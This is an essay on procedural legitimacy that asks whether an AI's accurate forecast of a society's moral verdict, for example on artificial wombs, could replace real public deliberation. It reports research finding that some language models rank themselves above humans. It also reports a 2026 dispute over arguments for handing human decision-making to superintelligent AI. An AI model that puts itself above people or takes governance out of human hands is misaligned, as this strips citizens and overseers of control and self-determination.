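# Procedural Legitimacy and AI Predictions of Society's Moral Verdicts on New Options

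## New moral options and proposals to predict society's verdict on them

Procedural legitimacy is the authority a collective decision gets from how people reached it, regardless of whether the decision is good. Political philosophers have long debated it in connection with kings, parliaments and courts, and artificial intelligence now raises a new case. Suppose a system could accurately forecast what a country would decide about an unfamiliar technology after years of public argument. Someone would then propose skipping the argument and adopting the forecast. Opponents hold that even a correct forecast would lack some of the authority of a society's own decision, because part of that authority comes from the society having debated the question itself.

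The problem is most acute for new options, which are things people could not do before and on which existing moral rules give no settled answer. Occasionally a technique lets people do something nobody had in mind when the rules took shape. Most inventions do not create new options in this sense. A faster train, for example, raises few moral questions that slower trains had not already raised.

### Mitochondrial donation in the UK

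Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, carry a little DNA separate from the DNA in the nucleus. A child inherits mitochondria from the mother. About one child in 5,000 is born with mutations in this DNA that can cause devastating and incurable disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals, the trust that offers the treatment. In pronuclear transfer, the technique now in use, an embryologist moves the nuclear DNA from the mother's fertilised egg into a donor's egg whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. The child has nuclear DNA from two parents and mitochondrial DNA mostly from the donor.

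British law banned mitochondrial donation in treatment, but the ban did not settle how to judge it morally, and people disagreed about what kind of act it was. In the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (2015), the MP David Burrowes insisted that an honest description would be genetic modification. Another MP, Steve Baker, argued that the technique altered the germ line, since the child's own descendants would also be free of the disease. The health minister, Jane Ellison, replied that it left nuclear DNA unchanged. She conceded that genetic modification had no universally agreed definition and that the government was using a working definition based on changes to nuclear DNA. A third MP, Fiona Bruce, pointed out that the government's own regulator had described pronuclear transfer as genetically modifying an embryo. A moral rule against genetically modifying embryos could hardly resolve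 the question while people disagreed about whether the rule applied.

The UK spent years considering mitochondria replacement techniques. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit them by regulation. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), convened an expert panel that reported on safety in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time the panel found nothing to indicate that the techniques were unsafe, but it wanted more experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *HFEA consultation on mitochondria replacement techniques* explains that an independent ethics review in 2012 concluded that the treatment would be an ethical option for families, provided that further research proved it safe and effective and that families got proper information and support. The health department consulted again in 2014, this time on the draft regulations.

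*Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015) describes a public dialogue with five strands, held between the ethics review and that last consultation. Thirty people met twice in workshops, and interviewers questioned almost 1,000 members of the public face to face in a representative survey. There were also two open meetings, a focus group of six people affected by mitochondrial disease, and an online questionnaire that drew 1,836 responses. Support was general but conditional on safety and regulation. The strands did not all agree, so a conclusion about what the public thought would depend on which strand it relied on. Over half of the people in the representative survey were very or fairly positive, but among those who chose to fill in the questionnaire, slightly more opposed the techniques than supported them.

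The House of Commons approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, according to UK Parliament's *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation* (2015). One MP, Robert Flello, complained that researchers had not yet finished the recommended safety tests, and another, Peter Bone, that 90 minutes was too short for the debate. Luciana Berger, speaking for Labour, would have welcomed more time but rejected the charge of haste because the Newcastle researchers had been working for 15 years. On 24 February, the House of Lords voted by 280 to 48 against delaying the regulations until a joint committee had reported on their safety, legality and key definitions, and the regulations went through, according to UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015).

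Another decade passed before any births were reported. The regulator, the HFEA, licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017 and decides on each patient separately; it reports having approved 35 by 1 July 2025. That month, the Newcastle team announced that seven women had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* that 22 women had by then started or completed the procedure. All eight babies were healthy at birth. Doctors detected no disease-causing mitochondrial DNA in five of them and levels of at most 20% in the other three, below the roughly 80% needed for symptoms. The team will continue to offer check-ups until the children are five.

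### Verdict, legitimacy, authority and moral truth

Parliament's February 2015 vote on mitochondrial donation was a verdict, meaning a society's collective decision on whether and how people may use a new option. The conditions of use matter as much as the permission. Britain allowed only two named techniques, in licensed clinics, for women at risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease, with each case approved individually.

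Society's verdict on an option is distinct from the moral truth about it. An MP who believed that altering the germ line is wrong learned on 3 February that 382 colleagues had voted the other way, not that the belief was false. The births of healthy babies in 2025 answered a worry about safety, but they did not refute the objection of principle. Some philosophers think that the right kind of deliberation can make certain moral claims true, but even they need to distinguish that deliberation from what a particular parliament decided.

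A verdict, like any collective decision, is legitimate if it is permissible to impose it on people who disagree with it. It has authority if it gives people a duty to comply even if they think it mistaken. A person can accept that a decision is legitimate but doubt that it has authority. For example, a clinic director might consider case-by-case approval a pointless burden on desperate families. If the regulations requiring approval are legitimate, the regulator may close the clinic for treating patients without it. If the regulations also have authority, the director ought to seek approval, and it would be wrong to dodge the rule even with no chance of getting caught.

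Being correct does not give a verdict either property. If a minister had issued identical rules by decree, the rules would have been just as wise or foolish as the ones Britain got, but the clinic director would have had a new and fairly strong complaint that Parliament had not given the minister the power to issue them. Lechterman observes in *The Perfect Politician* that philosophers today tend to agree that a well-functioning democracy is the most legitimate way to make binding decisions, but disagree about what makes it so.

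### An invented case: gestation outside the body

Society has already judged mitochondrial donation, so an example for thinking about forecasts has to be an option it has not yet judged. A hypothetical one is full gestation of a baby outside the body. A machine would take an embryo from the laboratory and carry it to term, and no one would be pregnant at any stage.

Much of what people believe about pregnancy does not apply to a fetus that develops entirely in an artificial womb. British law treats the woman who carries a child as its legal mother, but in this case no woman carries the child. Arguments about abortion usually weigh any claims a fetus has against a woman's claim over her own body. When the fetus is in a machine, it is unclear whether either genetic parent may have the machine switched off, or whether one may do so against the other's wishes. Some people would welcome the device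 because it would end the dangers of childbirth. Others would worry that an employer might offer to pay for it and disapprove of staff who preferred to be pregnant. Two people who agreed on every question about ordinary pregnancy could easily disagree about artificial wombs.

In this example, an AI system predicts that, after a dozen years of inquiries, protests, court cases and elections, the country would permit the machine under licence for women who cannot safely carry a child, and would forbid employers to pay for it. This is a predicted verdict, meaning a forecast of the verdict a society would reach if it deliberated for itself. The philosophical question assumes that the forecast is accurate, while how well present-day systems could make such a forecast is an empirical matter.

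### Where the idea comes from

Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" appeared in 1955, when election forecasting was still new. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces its inspiration to the pollster George Gallup, who predicted Franklin Roosevelt's victory in 1936, and to the UNIVAC I computer, which forecast Dwight Eisenhower's landslide in 1952. In the story, a supercomputer named Multivac picks a single "voter of the year", interviews him briefly, and works out from his answers and the other data it has collected who should run the country. The man it picks, Norman Muller, never casts a vote, and one of his interview questions is about the price of eggs. An older relative remembers when everybody voted. Asimov leaves open whether Multivac gets the answer right, and the reader's unease does not seem to depend on Multivac being wrong.

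In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a far more ambitious scheme called coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted to keep the programmers of a very powerful AI from permanently building their own moral opinions into it. The AI would instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes strongly agreed and hold back where they conflicted. It would therefore be predicting what improved versions of people would want, which the real people might vote down, whereas a forecast of a country's verdict on artificial gestation predicts what its people would decide as they are, with their existing newspapers and prejudices.

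The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed starting instead from people as they are. Each citizen would train a personal bot by answering surveys and sharing data, and the bots would negotiate with one another to draft and approve laws, reducing the role of human politicians or even replacing them. Lechterman notes that these laws could reflect a much fuller picture of what citizens want than an occasional vote can give. His most basic objection is that the scheme leaves out public debate, which many theorists of democracy think is how people form and test their preferences. This would be a problem for artificial gestation, because many citizens would have no view yet for their bots to learn.

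Mazeika and colleagues (2025) have since tried something similar on a language model. In *Utility Engineering*, they studied the preferences that such models express and found them surprisingly coherent and sometimes alarming. In some cases, a model's preferences ranked the model itself above human beings. As a remedy, the researchers simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lottery who learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. A language model played the members, with profiles drawn from US census data. The researchers then trained a model to match the preferences that these simulated citizens expressed after discussion. This reduced the model's political biases, including in scenarios outside the training.

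The experiment shows that developers can steer a model towards a simulated group's preferences, which is a useful engineering result. But people give weight to a real assembly partly because residents like themselves took part, and no residents took part in this simulated "assembly". Measuring political bias cannot settle whether its preferences have any of a real assembly's legitimacy.

### Three things to do with a prediction

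A government could use the forecast about artificial gestation to inform its deliberation. Ministers would publish it, campaigners would attack it, and Parliament would decide by its usual process, with the forecast as one more piece of evidence. Revel and Pénigaud favour a similar use of AI-made summaries of public opinion in general. They compare such summaries to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing the route, and they count using them to make binding decisions among the "dangerously misguided uses".

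Or the government could act on the forecast provisionally. The regulator might license a few clinics on the predicted terms while the public debate continued, and withdraw the licences if the public reached a different verdict. This option relies more on the forecast, although the actual verdict would still override it. Some of the interim effects, such as the birth of children, would be irreversible.

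Replacement goes further. It treats the predicted verdict as binding, so the deliberation being forecast never takes place, just as Multivac replaces the election. Defenders of the argument from procedural legitimacy object to replacement, but they can be comfortable with forecasts being published. Replacement also makes the forecast impossible to check, because society never reaches the verdict it was supposed to predict.

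### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies quarreled over the broader question of whether people should hand decisions to AI systems at all. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had complained in an October lecture of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. Ball said this consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

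On 25 November the news outlet Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which cited unnamed sources saying that many people inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills reported their reasoning as follows: once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", "we really want to turn it ..."; on another occasion he had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI opposed this view. Wang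 wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei responded the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, but Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes his accusation that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything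 different in their products".

Amodei's reply centred on a distinction between handing governance to AI and letting AI carry out a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei wrote that the first is "a terrible idea" and has mixed views on the second. (Castro notes that Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" earlier that month, about a gradual handover.) A predicted verdict does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Forecasting what the country would decide about artificial gestation is a well-defined task, but making the forecast binding is governance, even though the machine would be deferring to what people themselves would have chosen.

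Commentators differed over how much to believe the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's public record, but thought no AI company had a workable plan for keeping people in charge once superintelligent systems exist. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that he supported a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit.

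## The argument from procedural legitimacy, premise by premise

Amodei's distinction between governing and carrying out a task doesn't explain why a forecast shouldn't bind people if it only predicts what they themselves would have chosen. The argument from procedural legitimacy gives a reason in five steps.

1. Some new options need a single binding rule, although reasonable people disagree about what the rule should be.
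2. The authority of such a rule depends at least partly on the people it binds having contested and decided it.
3. A prediction of that process, however accurate, is not an instance of it.
4. So a predicted verdict lacks at least part of the authority that the real verdict would have.
5. That loss usually outweighs whatever a country would gain from replacement.

If these steps are right, a country should usually not let a forecast replace its own decision. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, and the other steps are premises that someone could reject.

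### Strong and weak versions

On a strong reading of premise 2, a rule has no authority unless the people it binds decided on it, so nobody would have a duty to comply with a predicted verdict. On a weak reading, a predicted verdict has some authority, but less than the real one.

Most people had no part in making most of the laws they live under, so the strong version implies that none of those laws gives them any duty, which is hard to believe. Even a rule that came from a forecast could have some claim on people. If every other clinic with an artificial womb followed the predicted licensing scheme, a clinic that ignored it would undermine a useful arrangement.

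The weak version is easier to believe, but it relies heavily on premise 5. Losing some authority might be acceptable if dangerous pregnancies would otherwise continue through a dozen years of debate. But Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* points to another loss, since citizens who leave politics to software get no practice in governing themselves. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of 1830s America, valued juries for this kind of training, although he thought them slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong.

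Opponents attack different parts of the argument. People who value procedures only for their results reject premise 2, and so may people who accept binding decisions from unelected judges or a randomly chosen citizens' assembly. Unequal participation is also a problem for premise 2, because if most citizens hardly took part, the real verdict may lack the authority that the forecast is supposed to lack. People who appeal to hypothetical consent dispute the move from premise 3 to step 4, since they suggest that what people would agree to can bind them even if they never agreed to it. Complaints about delay are objections to premise 5.

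### Why some options need one rule

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss who should choose the values built into AI systems, and their reasoning also applies to premise 1. If people could be certain which rule was right, whoever imposed it could justify it by showing that it was right. When people reasonably disagree, that justification is unavailable, and democrats hope a fair procedure can provide another. Steingrüber and Baum add that a restriction coerces people only if they cannot easily go elsewhere, so a supermarket that sells only vegan food coerces nobody if customers can easily buy meat at another shop.

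Premise 1 therefore covers only some new options, or parts of them. A country could let couples decide whether to use an artificial womb, but courts would need a rule for cases where one parent wants to switch the machine off and the other objects.

### Normative powers

Premise 3 seems obvious because a prediction is always distinct from what it predicts, but a correct prediction can still make the predicted act unnecessary. If a program correctly predicts the total an accountant would get from a column of figures, the accountant has no reason to add them up. Defenders of the argument have to show that a collective decision is more like a promise, which binds only if someone actually makes it.

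For this they can use the idea of a normative power, which is the ability to change people's duties or permissions by declaring or willing the change. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*, traces the idea to a 1972 paper by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Standard examples include promising, giving permission, waiving a claim and issuing an authoritative command. Raz required the change to come about "normatively and not causally". If Anna talks Ben into promising to feed a neighbour's cat, she has helped cause his duty, but only Ben has exercised a normative power.

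Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, explains that someone exercising a normative power wills a thing to be so "by way of that very willing". For Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, uttering a promise partly constitutes the obligation rather than causing it. A forecast of a promise therefore cannot create the obligation. A reliable prediction that Ben will promise tomorrow to feed the cat is good evidence that he will have a duty to feed it then, but he has no such duty today.

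Voting fits this pattern less neatly than promising does. A single vote rarely changes anyone's duties, so the power to change them belongs to the voters jointly, under rules about which marks on paper count. *Voting and Democracy* also sets out a common view that a vote simply expresses a preference. If that were all a vote did, a perfect survey would leave out very little. Premise 3 requires voting to be an act that changes something, such as who holds an office.

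*Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) acknowledges that normative powers are controversial. Chang describes a rival account by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which promises bind because of a general principle of fidelity that nobody could reasonably reject, with no special power involved. Scanlon's account doesn't undermine Premise 3, because his principle also applies only once somebody has promised.

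Lewinsohn's own objection is more awkward. Raz thought people could promise without a social convention about what counts as a promise, and Lewinsohn argues that they could not. If conventions settle which acts count as deciding, perhaps a country could adopt one under which forecasts count. But it would still have to justify that convention. As Chang notes, thieves have a norm against informing on one another, and that norm gives nobody a good reason to keep quiet.

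### The exit poll, the proposal and the jury

Suppose an exit poll is perfectly accurate. That night the government cancels the election, burns the ballots unopened and swears in the poll's winner. The right person has taken office, but most people would still be outraged.

The case supports the argument less than it first appears to, because the voters had already voted. If an accidental fire had destroyed the ballots, using the exit poll to reconstruct the result might be sensible. Replacing a procedure with a prediction is more like taking a perfect poll a month earlier and then holding no vote, so that nobody has given the winner the job. Some of the outrage is probably fear of what such a government would do next, which is a worry about outcomes. Revel and Pénigaud offer a reason that does not depend on that fear. Everyone can see how voting treats people as equals, and can see that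 everyone else sees it too. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could lack this openness.

The clearest support for premise 3 is an example that doesn't involve government. Anna knows for certain that Ben would say yes if she proposed marriage. If she never asks, they are not engaged. If she somehow registered the marriage without him, he would have a serious complaint, and fear of error could not explain it because her prediction was correct. It is unclear how much this example shows about politics, because governments rule over people who never agreed to be ruled.

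Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, thinks authority can arise even without consent. If it would be wrong for people to refuse consent to an arrangement, the arrangement can have authority over them as if they had consented. He calls this normative consent and does not extend it to invasive acts. It would not make Ben a husband, since he would do nothing wrong by declining to marry. A defender of replacement could argue that it would be wrong for citizens to refuse rule by accurate forecasts. That seems hard to show, since citizens who refused would only be asking to keep deciding for themselves.

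Estlund also argues that, within limits, a proper jury verdict creates moral duties even when it is mistaken. The jailer must not release a convicted prisoner, and nobody may privately punish a defendant whom the jury acquitted. If a court jailed people without trial because its software always correctly predicted what a jury would say, that would seem plainly unjust to the defendants, who never got a hearing.

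Estlund's theory does not fully explain why a jury's verdict would bind and a perfect prediction of it would not. He holds that verdicts bind partly because trials tend to get the answer right, and software that perfectly predicts juries would be right as often as they are. He also requires a procedure to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, but the software would fail that requirement only if someone could reasonably object to it. The jury case supports the argument mainly for people who already think a trial does more than separate the guilty from the innocent.

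### Standing instructions and proxies

In other cases predictions do seem to bind people. An investor tells a broker to sell if a share falls below £10, and the sale is valid even if the investor is asleep at the time. A voter who is abroad appoints his sister as proxy. She votes as she thinks he would want, and her guess counts as his vote. But both the investor and the voter had authorised someone to act for them, within limits, and could have changed their minds. If the voter had not appointed his sister, she could not have cast his vote, however well she knew his opinions.

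*Democracy Without Voting* proposes running whole elections on standing instructions. People would choose a party when they enrolled as electors, and officials would count these preferences on a fixed date. Electors could switch parties at any time except during a short freeze before the count. Nobody would vote on the day, but every preference counted would be one that an elector had chosen. One worry is that people would never get round to updating their choice. The paper's reply is that many voters already behave that way.

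AI versions of the proxy already exist. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for the people who set them up. Each agent interviews its user, stores a record of the user's views and can join debates by itself. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent submits, and they receive a weekly email with an action to check. They have authorised the agent only in a weak sense, since they need not know about most of the debates it joins.

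The results also cast doubt on how well the agents represented their users. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745, than opinions written after an interview on the topic, which averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The second average comes from only 33 opinions, and similarity is a rough guide to accuracy. Still, Low and colleagues reasonably suspect that the language model was partly supplying its own view, and an agent would have little else to rely on if its user had never discussed artificial wombs.

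Some proposals use AI to represent people who have not authorised it. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) looks at a local vote in Aarau, Switzerland, in which 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people took part, and examines how the outcome changes if AI represents those who abstained. It concedes that people often have legitimate reasons to abstain and that abstaining can carry "a powerful message", which an AI that voted for them would erase. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses personal agents that could vote for the citizens who set them up, control them and so authorise them. It also uses language models to estimate a whole population's preferences from a sample of under 30%, although the people outside the sample have not authorised this.

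### Could a society vote to be bound by predictions?

If one person can appoint a proxy, perhaps a country can too. Suppose a referendum approves a law under which forecasts of the public's verdict on new options take effect automatically. Legislatures often delegate decisions, as the British Parliament did with mitochondrial donation. A forecast would get its authority from the referendum, much as ministers' regulations get theirs from Parliament. The argument therefore counts much less against replacement that people have chosen than against replacement that a government or a company imposes.

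The referendum would leave some problems unresolved. Voters would be giving instructions about options nobody had yet thought of, which is far vaguer than telling a broker when to sell. The arrangement might also be hard to end. Revel and Pénigaud argue that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation, and that authorisation would become unconditional if a supposedly superintelligent system shaped decisions, because nobody would seem qualified to resist its judgement. Parliament could keep the right to reject each forecast within, say, six months, but the more seriously it used that right, the less deliberation the forecast would replace.

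No one could skip the referendum by predicting that it would pass, either, because that prediction would need authority from somewhere. A further prediction that people would accept the first one would also need authority, so at some point people have to make an actual decision.

### Who decides and what is true

The argument is about who decides, not what is true, because a verdict can have authority without being morally right. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* distinguishes theoretical authority over what to believe from practical authority over what to do. An accurate forecast has theoretical authority about what the country would decide, but the argument holds that it lacks at least some of the practical authority of a decision. Someone who thinks the predicted rules on artificial gestation are morally perfect can still accept that Parliament should make them.

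Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that knowing what should be done gives someone the right to rule. He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise.

### Does premise 2 beg the question?

A defender of replacement will object that premise 2 assumes what it ought to prove, because it asserts that deciding matters apart from what people decide, which is the point in dispute. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan made a similar objection to Estlund's defence of democracy. Caplan thought "because I know best" a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and found Estlund's appeal to what is generally acceptable close to circular. Estlund argued in Cato Unbound (2006) that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or graduates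 know best, and that this is enough to defeat a claim to rule on that basis. His defence has less force against a forecast, because its makers need to claim only that they know what the citizens would say, not that they know better.

Steingrüber and Baum raise a related difficulty for democratic procedures in general. Rules such as equal votes rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected could reasonably reject, so the procedure needs a justification from outside itself. They do not consider this objection decisive.

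The test cases give premise 2 a little independent support, because people with no theory of legitimacy still object to the cancelled election. A full defence needs a reason for valuing the decision process that would hold even if forecasts were perfect and that fits actual politics, in which most people do little more than vote. The first condition is hard to meet by appealing to the good results of debate, and an appeal to equality or self-government must be reconciled with the second.

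Lafont (2017) suggests one such reason in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*. She opposes giving binding power to deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. She is willing to grant that the sample accurately shows what the public would think after deliberating. But she objects that deliberation is supposed above all to convince the people whom the decision will bind, and the rest of the public has not deliberated. The same objection applies to a forecast, where no one has deliberated at all. If the country adopted the predicted rules on artificial gestation tomorrow, its citizens would still hold the opinions they have today. Those who would have been won over by a dozen years of argument would have to obey rules they still opposed.

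## Legitimacy that rests on results

Lafont holds that a democracy owes its citizens persuasion. Many philosophers instead judge procedures mainly by the results they tend to produce, which makes it unclear why anyone should deliberate if a forecast would produce the same results. The answer depends on which results count. On epistemic accounts, which judge procedures by whether their decisions are correct, an accurate forecast does almost as well as the deliberation it replaces. A forecast may do worse on accounts that value citizens' willingness to accept and follow a decision, because people often respond differently to a rule they chose than to the same rule imposed on them.

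### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability p of voting correctly, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability P that the majority is right is then

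P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one half, P rises and approaches 1 as the group grows.

If people are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 57% of the time in a group of three, about 84% in a group of 101, and more than 99.9% in a group of 1,001. Accuracy rises more slowly with group size when people are closer to guessing. Estlund illustrates the theorem with 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time and calls their majority "almost certain" to be right, but the formula gives only about 73%. It would take roughly 10,000 such people to reach 98%.

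Suppose an AI predicts how the group of 101 would vote. It gets the majority right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to whether the majority is correct. The forecast gives the right answer if the majority would have been right and the AI predicted it (0.95 × 0.84), or if the majority would have been wrong and the AI mispredicted it (0.05 × 0.16). These add up to about 81%, so replacing the vote with the forecast lowers the country's accuracy by about three percentage points. Even if every one of the AI's errors fell on a case where the majority would have been right, the forecast would still be correct about 79% of the time.

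Someone who values voting only as a way to find the right answer has little reason to insist on a vote or to settle for a forecast of one. An AI that answered the moral question directly, and was right 90% of the time, would be more accurate than either. For them, predicting the public's verdict makes sense only while the public is the best guide available.

### What the theorem assumes

Real voters tend to make the same mistakes, because they read the same newspapers and rely on the same witnesses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but not from having a common cause. Suppose the evidence about artificial wombs is misleading one time in ten, and that misleading evidence makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters makes the majority almost always right in the other nine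 cases and almost always wrong in the tenth, so its accuracy never gets much above 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a revised theorem with the more modest conclusion that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

Estlund has two further doubts. First, political questions often have more than two answers, and a majority that chooses well between the last two may have already eliminated a better one. Second, voters can be right less often than chance. If most people in a society are racist, they may be wrong about race nearly every time. When each of 101 people is right only 45% of the time, their majority is right about 16% of the time. The 95%-accurate forecast is then right about 19% of the time, and it does better than the majority only because it sometimes mispredicts a verdict that is wrong.

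Steingrüber and Baum point out that supporters of rule by experts can also use the theorem, by letting only experts vote. If eleven experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time, more often than the majority of the 101 ordinary voters. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem applies only when there is an objectively correct answer. That is awkward for people who wanted a vote because they were unsure whether moral questions have one.

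### Landemore's case from diversity

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) argues that democracies make good decisions because of cognitive diversity, meaning variety in how people see a problem, look for solutions and predict what will happen. She gives this diversity more weight than the number of voters. She draws on two results by Lu Hong and Scott Page, one about voting and one about deliberation.

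When a group averages its members' guesses, differences between the guesses help cancel errors. The squared error of the average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose 10 of every 100 artificial gestations will fail, and three advisers guess 6, 10 and 17. Their average guess is 11, which is off by 1. Their squared errors (16, 0 and 49) average 21.7, and the variance of their guesses is 20.7, so the group's squared error is 1. More variety doesn't always help, because a wild guess raises the average squared error as well as the variance.

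Landemore illustrates deliberation with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single juror doubts that the defendant is guilty. He has little more than a hunch, but as the others argue with him, they each notice something different in the evidence, and the jury acquits. She also draws on Hong and Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best ones. She infers that including more people is usually the easiest way to get smarter decisions, even if the newcomers are less able on average. When there are too many people to hold a discussion, she would rather pick representatives by lottery than elect them.

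*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem with an example, adapted here to artificial wombs. There are four possible licensing rules, ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). A doctor can improve rule 1 to rule 2 and rule 3 to rule 4, but sees no way to improve rule 2. A lawyer can only improve rule 2 to rule 3. The doctor does better on average, but ten doctors who think alike, starting from rule 1, get stuck at rule 2, while one doctor and one lawyer together reach rule 4.

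Romaniega argues that the theorem's assumptions almost contain its conclusion. The theorem assumes that the best problem-solver competes as a team of clones, that nobody ever makes a proposal worse, and that somebody can always improve any proposal short of the best. Under assumptions Romaniega considers more realistic, ability beats diversity. The theorem also requires everyone to rank the options the same way, which is a serious problem for new options. People who disagree about whether artificial gestation demeans motherhood will not agree on which licensing rule is an improvement.

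Landemore rejects rule by experts because "the more reliable knower is actually the group as a whole". Even if she is right, her argument gives people no reason to prefer the public's verdict to an accurate forecast of it, because such a forecast already includes whatever the group's diversity contributed. Current systems may well lose some of that diversity, as Low and colleagues' agents did, but this objection applies only to inaccurate forecasts.

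### Estlund's acceptability test

Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, requires more than correctness. He starts by asking why a country should not settle its laws by tossing a coin. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence, since nobody can affect the result, and it costs much less than an election. Almost nobody would accept it, so Estlund concludes that people want more than fairness from a vote. They also expect the decision to be made with some intelligence. He therefore requires a procedure to do better than chance, which is a low bar, and to be acceptable to every reasonable or, in his term, "qualified" point of view. He holds that a society should use the most accurate procedure that passes the second test.

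A point of view is qualified unless it has a disqualifying flaw, such as being crazy or vicious. People who think their race should rule others do not get a veto. But a mistaken point of view can still be qualified. For example, Estlund says that even if the pope had a direct line to God, it would not follow that a government could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

An AI that would pass a test of correctness alone may fail this second test. A forecast that is right 81% of the time is much more accurate than a coin toss, but Estlund also requires that all qualified points of view be able to agree that the procedure tends to get things right. A nurse might object to the predicted rules on artificial gestation because nobody can check the forecast against a verdict the country never reached, a private company trained the system, and a good record on tax referendums is little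 evidence of accuracy on a completely new kind of question. Her doubts are neither crazy nor vicious, so on Estlund's theory they could deprive the forecast of authority even if it was accurate.

A good track record could remove that obstacle. Suppose the government sealed forecasts of 30 real deliberations on new options, opened each one after the country had decided, and found that 29 matched the outcome. The nurse's doubts about accuracy would then be much harder to defend, and it is not obvious what else in Estlund's theory would rule out the forecast.

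Estlund's critics already think his test permits too much. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that it does not block every form of rule by the knowledgeable, and *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that it allows procedures that reduce the power of the ignorant instead of raising the power of experts. A forecast might pass for a similar reason, since it does not rank any citizen's judgement above another's. But it gives a good deal of power to whoever runs the system, and a qualified objector could fairly complain about that.

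### Raz and Arneson

On Raz's service conception, better guidance can create authority by itself. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's, and acknowledges that many readers found his answer implausible. The core of his answer is the normal justification thesis, according to which an authority's directives bind a person if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the directives than by weighing those reasons herself. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's answer to governments that use AI.

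Two other claims go with it. The dependence thesis is that directives should reflect the reasons that apply to the people who receive them. The pre-emption thesis is that directives should replace those people's own weighing of the reasons, rather than be one more thing to weigh. A clinic director who wants the fetuses in her care to survive might do better by following a regulator's temperature limits than by working out her own. If so, the limits bind her even if nobody voted on them, and she should not reconsider them every day.

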